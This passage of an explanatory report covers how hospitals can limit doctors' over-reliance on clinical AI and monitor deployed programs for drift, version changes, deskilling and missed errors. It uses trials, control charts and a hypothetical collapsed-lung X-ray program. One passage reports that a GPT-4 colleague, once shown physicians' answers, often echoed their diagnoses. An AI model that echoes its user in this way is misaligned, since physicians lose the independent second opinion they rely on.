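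A hospital can avoid this problem by basing its warnings on its own test results. When the collapsed-lung program clears an X-ray that shows no chest drain, the screen could display "misses about 1 in 4 untreated collapses". This warning doesn't depend on another program detecting the mistake. But it would appear on more than 9,000 of the 10,000 X-rays in the test, and doctors would soon stop reading it, so the hospital should show it only when the doctor has recorded symptoms that suggest a collapse.

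### Whether the doctor or the program answers first

Another way to protect doctors' judgement is to ask them to commit to an answer before they see the program's. Xu and colleagues found that physicians deferred to an LLM more when they saw its explanation first, which supports this arrangement. A second trial seems to be evidence against it.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. Some physicians read the AI's analysis before giving their own. Others answered first, using references such as PubMed, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The AI also produced a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

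| | Average score | Gain over physicians without AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | |
| AI answers first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15.0) |
| Physician answers first | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was one of several comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than a single planned comparison.

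The results are compatible with Xu's because the studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues measured deference, which helps when the program is right and harms when it is wrong. Everett and colleagues measured the average score with an AI that usually did better than the physicians. With such an AI, an order of work that makes physicians defer more will tend to raise the average, even if it also makes them accept more of the AI's mistakes.

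Whether doctors or the program should answer first depends on the program's accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose doctors working alone are right 70% of the time. If they answer first, they accept 64% of the program's corrections and are misled by 35% of its mistakes, like Chanda's physicians. If they see the program's answer first, these rates rise to 80% and 50%. With a program that is right in 90% of cases, doctors will be right 85% of the time if they answer first and 88% if the program does. On a weak spot where the program is right in only 40% of cases, they will be right 63% of the time if they answer first and 59% if the program does. The two orders are equally good when the program is right about 69% of the time.

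Part of the difference in Everett's trial may also come from the AI. When it answered second, it had been given the physician's answer and often repeated the physician's diagnoses. It also failed to show the comparison table in 10% of these cases. Hiding the physician's answer from the AI until both have finished would prevent this copying, and a fixed display could make the table appear every time. With these changes, the physicians who answered first might have done better.

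A hospital can have the doctor read first for some patients and the program read first for others. With the collapsed-lung program, the doctor should record her own reading before seeing the program's if the patient has suspicious symptoms and no drain, because the program's errors are most dangerous in these cases. Recording her reading also lets the hospital measure over-reliance in daily work.

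### Letting the program decide how much human attention a case gets

Warnings and a fixed order both leave the doctor to decide how far to trust each output. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, largely avoided that decision by using AI to distribute the work. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI could therefore reduce the number of readers, but it could not clear a woman by itself because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

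In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Many are cancers that the screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
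|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This study included nearly 106,000 women, which makes it much stronger evidence than any of the vignette experiments. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The rate of interval cancers in the trial was 12% lower with AI (a ratio of 0.88), but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be up to 18% higher with AI. The trial therefore does not establish the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, and they succeeded.

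The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others may have grown so slowly that treatment was unnecessary, and two years is too short to tell.

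The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from distributing the work and how much from this help. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides some broader evidence for dividing the work. The researchers used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. But these arrangements weren't assigned at random, so the tasks that people chose to divide may have been better suited to AI.

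Distributing work by AI risk score means that a cancer the AI wrongly rates as low risk gets one reader instead of two, and that reader may be less alert. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

A hospital could use the collapsed-lung program in a similar way. The software would move flagged X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue but never show the night doctor a "clear" result, so she couldn't over-rely on one. She might still take the lack of an urgent call as good news, so the hospital should tell staff not to treat it as evidence that an X-ray is clear.

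### What the law and juries reward

Staff are more likely to keep to limits if breaking them has consequences. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Article names. Article 14 will apply from the same dates as Article 13.

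The law usefully names the problem, but making people aware of it is a weak remedy, as Qazi's first trial suggests. A hospital that wants to comply in substance should be able to show how often its staff catch planted errors.

Article 14 is more specific about software that identifies people remotely. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this disproportionate. If both people only compare the photographs, they may well accept the same lookalike. The rule would protect innocent people better if one of the two had to check something other than the face, such as where the person was at the time.

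Lawsuits can influence doctors more directly. In a March 2026 study, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed something an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% blamed the radiologist if she had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had read it both before and after. If the jurors were split evenly between the two versions, the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

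This gives radiologists a selfish reason to record their own reading first, which is also the safer order where the program is weak. But most mock jurors still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice. Mock jurors respond to a short description without hearing experts or debating a verdict for days, so real juries might behave differently. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits may decide it is safest never to contradict a flag, and some patients would then have unnecessary tests or treatment. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by defending staff who followed the limits and wrote down why they disagreed with the program.

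### Whether doctors make the program's decisions worse

All of these arrangements keep a doctor involved. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in *JAMA*, that this may soon harm patients. They claim that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who tries to correct the AI's errors will probably introduce more errors than she removes. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), their reasons are that experts tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that doctors may lose their skills as they rely on AI. The *JAMA* article predicts that AI could be ready to work alone in some medical tasks by 2030.

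A lot of evidence supports the central claim. The article relies on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro's team. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives that analysis's results in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores usually vary. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but trailed the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the two by 0.35. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026), a reanalysis of 8,723 readings by clinicians, those with AI did better than those without it but worse than the AI alone in all six settings.

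The physicians who used CORA also scored about five percentage points lower than CORA alone. They avoided 31 of its mistakes but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where it was right.

The analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, concluded that clinicians with AI did not outperform AI alone on average, which Medical Economics quotes. But the analysis supports the article less than it first appears to, because a minority of teams beat both clinicians and AI working alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

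Everett's trial can be compared with the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues because it used the same vignettes and scoring. In Goh's trial, according to Epocrates, GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians with access to it scored 76%. In Everett's, physicians using a structured version scored 82 to 85%, and the AI alone was not significantly better. Everett's physicians were more used to LLMs, which may explain some of the improvement, but much of the original gap seems to have come from how physicians worked with the program.

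*First, do NOHARM* (2025) also found that physicians with AI did worse than the best LLMs alone. If the physicians had added all of their GPT-5.4 assistant's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant. The physicians therefore knew things the AI had missed, but left out too much of what it suggested.

The American Medical Association's reply does not address this evidence. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, and patients' preferences matter, but they don't show which option would save more lives.

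A better reply is that the evidence is limited. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of it comes from simulated cases, and they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients. Two of Emanuel's three coauthors have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

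The more important problem is that the argument is about averages. The next table uses the same rates as the earlier example, for doctors who are right 70% of the time alone and answer before they see the program's output:

| How often the program is right | Doctor alone | Doctor with program | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 76% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 85% | 90% |

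The doctor does best alone when the program's accuracy is below the 56% break-even calculated earlier, the program does best alone when its accuracy is above 81%, and the two do best together in between. One program can fall into all three ranges, depending on the kind of patient. Emanuel and colleagues could therefore be right about most of a hospital's cases, while the rest still need a doctor.

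A hospital considering whether to remove the doctor should score the program alone, the doctor alone, and the two together on each kind of case. If the program alone does best on a kind of case, even after the hospital has tried a better arrangement of the work and counted the most harmful errors separately, requiring a doctor to approve every output is worse for patients' health. The hospital would then need a good reason to keep the requirement, such as a legal duty or too few cases to be sure of the result.

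## Keeping the limits current after deployment

The limits for the collapsed-lung program come from a test of one version on 10,000 X-rays. They can become wrong if the hospital's patients or machines change, if the supplier changes the program, or if the doctors who use it change how they work.

### When patients and equipment change

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to predict which of its more than five million primary care patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) calculated how well the score worked in 2016, the year its training data came from, and in later years. They counted the top tenth of scores as high risk.

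| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| High-risk patients who did so (positive predictive value) | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

By 2020 the score produced about 18,000 more false positives, although its accuracy had not changed. The main reason seems to be that the score always ranks a tenth of patients as high risk, while fewer veterans went into hospital during the pandemic. At the same sensitivity, the fall in admissions alone would have lowered the predictive value to about 14.4%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop in predictive value. Kolla and colleagues found it by going back through old records, in an analysis that began in 2023.

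A team that included Google researchers noticed a similar problem much sooner. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram program silently at 12 British screening sites in 2023, with alarm thresholds based on data from 2016. After about two weeks, they saw that the program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team changed the thresholds, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They could spot the problem quickly because they could count recalls without waiting to learn who had cancer.

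Other early signs are just as easy to count. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four programs in one large healthcare organization. The programs' stated probabilities often became inaccurate before they got worse at ranking patients by risk. The decline was more strongly linked to missing or late input data than to changes in the patients. The study does not name the programs, so it is hard to know how typical they are.

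### When the program changes

A conventional medical device stays the same until its manufacturer releases a new version. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, explains that the plan describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will carry them out. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application for each one. But the FDA's agreement to a change doesn't show that the hospital's own test results still apply to the changed program.

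A supplier of an LLM service may replace the underlying model overnight without changing the product's name or screen. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for LLMs that grade the output of other medical programs, and count every such replacement as a new version. They also cite an audit of software that drafts medical notes, in which an LLM checked suspected errors. Changing only that LLM's instructions raised the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

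*PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating every pre-deployment test after a change. That is sensible for a new model, but few hospitals could run a four-month silent test for every small update. A hospital can match the retest to the change:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model or version | All stored test cases, with each weak spot scored separately; the alarm threshold and calibration; then a short silent test |
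| New instructions for an LLM, or new sources for it to search | Stored cases, several times each, including questions it should decline to answer |
| New scanner or scanner software | Recent images from that scanner, and the alarm threshold |
| New screen layout or style of explanation | Over-reliance, using planted errors |

A hospital that retrains a program on its own patients, as Epic now recommends for its sepsis model, has also created a new version.

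Stored cases are most useful for running the old and new versions of a program on the same cases. Suppose both versions of the collapsed-lung program find 180 of the 200 stored collapses. The new version finds 139 of the 140 with a chest drain, up from 136, but only 41 of the 60 without one, down from 44. The program may have become worse at finding collapses without a drain, its weak spot, even though the total is unchanged.

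The hospital should judge whether the drop is real by looking at the cases where the two versions gave different results. If the new version misses five untreated collapses that the old one found, and finds two that the old one missed, the difference could easily be due to chance, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time. A split of eight to one would be much stronger evidence, since equally good versions would produce one at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

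Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a stored test set stops being independent once its results guide changes to the program. A hospital should therefore keep some cases that neither it nor the supplier uses to adjust the program.

The contract should require the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available until the hospital finishes retesting. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly recommends a plan for returning to the previous version. If a supplier won't agree, the hospital can run a few dozen stored cases every week to detect unannounced changes.

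### When the users change

Doctors who get used to a program may become worse at working without it. This matters when the program is unavailable and when a doctor has to catch its mistakes.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI was on some days and off on others. Before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

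Loss of skill is one possible explanation, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies, with or without AI, in the three months after its introduction, compared with 795 in the three months before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex.

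A Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
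| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Their later rate looks higher than their first mainly because the doctors who found the most polyps did a larger share of the later colonoscopies. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the two rates were about the same. But these doctors were gaining experience during the study, and their later patients were older, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a drop of about five points.

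The Norwegian study is larger and tracked each doctor for longer, but its doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the adenomas they missed were probably mostly small. The Norwegian study could have overlooked such a change because it didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres.

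The Polish result is a good reason to check for loss of skill, but it does not prove that AI causes it. The study's design is closer to what most hospitals will face, since they will keep using their programs and occasionally have to work without them. A hospital can have its radiologists read a random sample of X-rays without the program each month and track their accuracy. Reading without the program may also help them keep their skills.

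### What to record and review

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs it developed itself. The clinic found that two had stopped receiving images simply by counting how often each program ran. In one case, someone had changed the text description of a type of MRI scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the program.

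For the collapsed-lung program, the hospital should record these details for every X-ray:

- the program's version and threshold, its output and the time, or the fact that it gave no output
- the X-ray machine, the patient's position and whether there was a chest drain
- the doctor's own reading, if she recorded one first, and what she did after seeing the output
- any later CT scan, return visit or change of diagnosis

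Someone also has to look for mistakes the staff missed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing random samples of cases the program did not flag and of cases where the program and a clinician agreed, since both may have made the same error. As in the silent test, the reviewers should not know the program's answer.

An override is a decision to reject the program's output. For some programs, Mayo's radiologists can accept a result, send it for correction or reject it, and the software counts each choice. These counts are useful but often hard to interpret. Suppose the collapsed-lung program flags 168 X-rays a month and radiologists normally reject about 123 of the flags as false alarms. If they start rejecting only 95, the program may have improved, or they may have stopped checking carefully. The hospital can find out by having another radiologist read the 73 accepted X-rays without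 seeing the flags. If only 45 show a collapse, radiologists are now accepting 28 false alarms a month.

A rise in overrides is just as ambiguous, because the program may have become worse or the staff may have lost trust in it. The hospital should check a sample of overrides too. It should calculate the over-reliance and under-reliance rates from cases where doctors recorded their own reading first.

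### A control chart for the X-ray program

A control chart shows whether a weekly count has changed by more than chance would explain. The silent test lasted 16 weeks, with about 625 X-rays and 42 flags a week. The usual random variation in the number of flags, its standard deviation, is

√(625 × 0.067 × 0.933) ≈ 6.25.

Control charts commonly raise an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations from the average, here below 24 or above 60 flags. This detects sudden changes but is slow to detect small ones. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small differences from week to week, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes it as effective for gradual changes. Each week, the hospital calculates

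new total = old total + this week's flags − 45,

and replaces any negative total with zero. The 45 is the average of 42 plus an allowance of 3, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The hospital investigates when the total exceeds 25, or four standard deviations. Suppose the X-ray machines get a software upgrade at the start of week 3:

| Week | Flags | Change (flags − 45) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
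| 1 | 40 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 51 | +6 | 6 |
| 4 | 47 | +2 | 8 |
| 5 | 53 | +8 | 16 |
| 6 | 49 | +4 | 20 |
| 7 | 46 | +1 | 21 |
| 8 | 52 | +7 | 28 |

No single week comes near 60 flags, but the total passes 25 in week 8. If the weekly average rose by six flags, this chart would take eight or nine weeks to raise an alarm, compared with more than 30 for the single-week limit. If the average didn't change, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every six years. A second total can track decreases in the same way.

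An alarm shows that the number of flags has changed, but not why. The upgrade may be causing false positives, or more patients may have collapsed lungs. The hospital should check what changed around week 3 and have someone review recent flags.

This chart would not detect a worsening weak spot. The hospital sees only about four untreated collapses a week, so the program would raise about one fewer flag a week if its sensitivity for them fell from 73% to 50%. The hospital needs a separate count of missed collapses among patients without a drain. If sensitivity stayed at 73%, it would expect about 12 misses among 45 such patients in three months, and 21 or more would be a clear warning. Kelly and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because cancers were rare and the results varied a lot from week to week.

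### Two ways that outcomes mislead

A correct alarm can look false if staff act on it, which is one reason to test a program silently first. Suppose a sepsis program flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If staff respond quickly and prevent 20 of those cases, the recorded predictive value will be 20% instead of 40%. The hospital might raise the alarm threshold because the program seems inaccurate, and lose much of the benefit. A program retrained on these records could learn to give similar patients low scores.

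Once the outputs are visible, the hospital can allow for this by introducing the program on a few wards first and comparing their patients with those on similar wards that don't have it yet. The problem is smaller for the collapsed-lung program, because a flag can't change whether the lung had collapsed when the X-ray was taken. Reviewers can still judge that later, as long as they don't see the flag.

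Missed cases that nobody discovers cause the opposite error, and they also make it hard for doctors to learn from outcomes. In the silent test, the program found 44 untreated collapses and missed 16. If doctors had discovered only four of the 16 misses, the program's sensitivity would have appeared to be 92% (44 of 48) instead of 73%. The hospital might then have thought the program was close to qualifying for wider use. Worse, if doctors began to trust the program more and checked less, they would discover fewer misses, and its measured sensitivity would rise.

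Random review helps but takes a lot of work, because only about one in 570 cleared X-rays without a drain shows a collapse. Reviewing 500 at random would usually find one or none. Suppose that over four months the hospital spends about 33 hours reviewing the 500 that scored just below the threshold and a random 500 of the other 8,579. Each collapse found in the random group represents about 17 among the 8,579. If the reviewers find none in that group, then by the rule of three, there could still be up to about 51. The hospital should therefore also search patients' later records, as in the silent test, and treat its count of misses as a minimum.

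### When to suspend use

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance. Otherwise, staff who like the program may keep finding reasons to wait for more data. For the collapsed-lung program, the rules could be:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A version, threshold or setting that the hospital has not tested | Stop using the output, or return to the tested version |
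| No output, or many missing inputs | Treat the affected X-rays as unread |
| A CUSUM total above 25 | Investigate within a week and review recent cases |
| 21 or more misses among 45 untreated collapses | Correct the miss rate in the limits, and suspend any use that is no longer safe |
| Serious harm to a patient after staff followed the limits | Suspend that use until the hospital has found the cause |

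The hospital can suspend one use of the program and keep another. Even if the program found only half of untreated collapses, its flags could still speed up readings, but nobody should rely on it to clear an X-ray. The hospital should find out why performance fell before asking for retraining, because retraining won't fix a mislabelled scan.

### What incident reports and recalls leave out

Regulators collect reports of harm from medical devices, and manufacturers recall devices with known faults. These reports and recalls can alert a hospital to a problem that has appeared elsewhere, but they don't show how often a program is wrong. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that relying on incident reports will probably not be enough, because people typically report few problems with medical devices.

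A missed collapsed lung is reported only if someone discovers the collapse, looks at the earlier X-ray, notices that the program cleared it and decides to report it. If each step happened half the time, 16 misses would produce one report. Even if every miss were reported, calculating an error rate would still require the total number of cases, as with the wrongful arrests.

Reports work better for failures that staff can see. At Mayo, specialists often reported that a program for outlining blood vessels in the head and neck had produced nothing. They then had to do the work by hand, which raised the typical time from 19 to 44 minutes. By contrast, Kolla and colleagues had to analyse millions of records to find the extra false positives from the veterans' score.

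Recalls have similar gaps. The veterans' score became less useful when patients' circumstances changed, though the software had no new fault for a manufacturer to correct. LLM tools not regulated as devices may never appear in a list of recalls. When a manufacturer responds to a recall with a software update, the hospital has a new version to retest.

A hospital also cannot assume that the manufacturer is watching for problems. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, US and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

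Hospitals that use the same version and threshold can partly make up for this by sharing their results. Four hospitals of the same size would see 60 untreated collapses in one month, instead of the four months that one hospital needs. If the program became worse at all of them, they would find out much sooner. If it became worse at only one, comparing results would give them reason to look for a cause in that hospital's machines, patients or staff.
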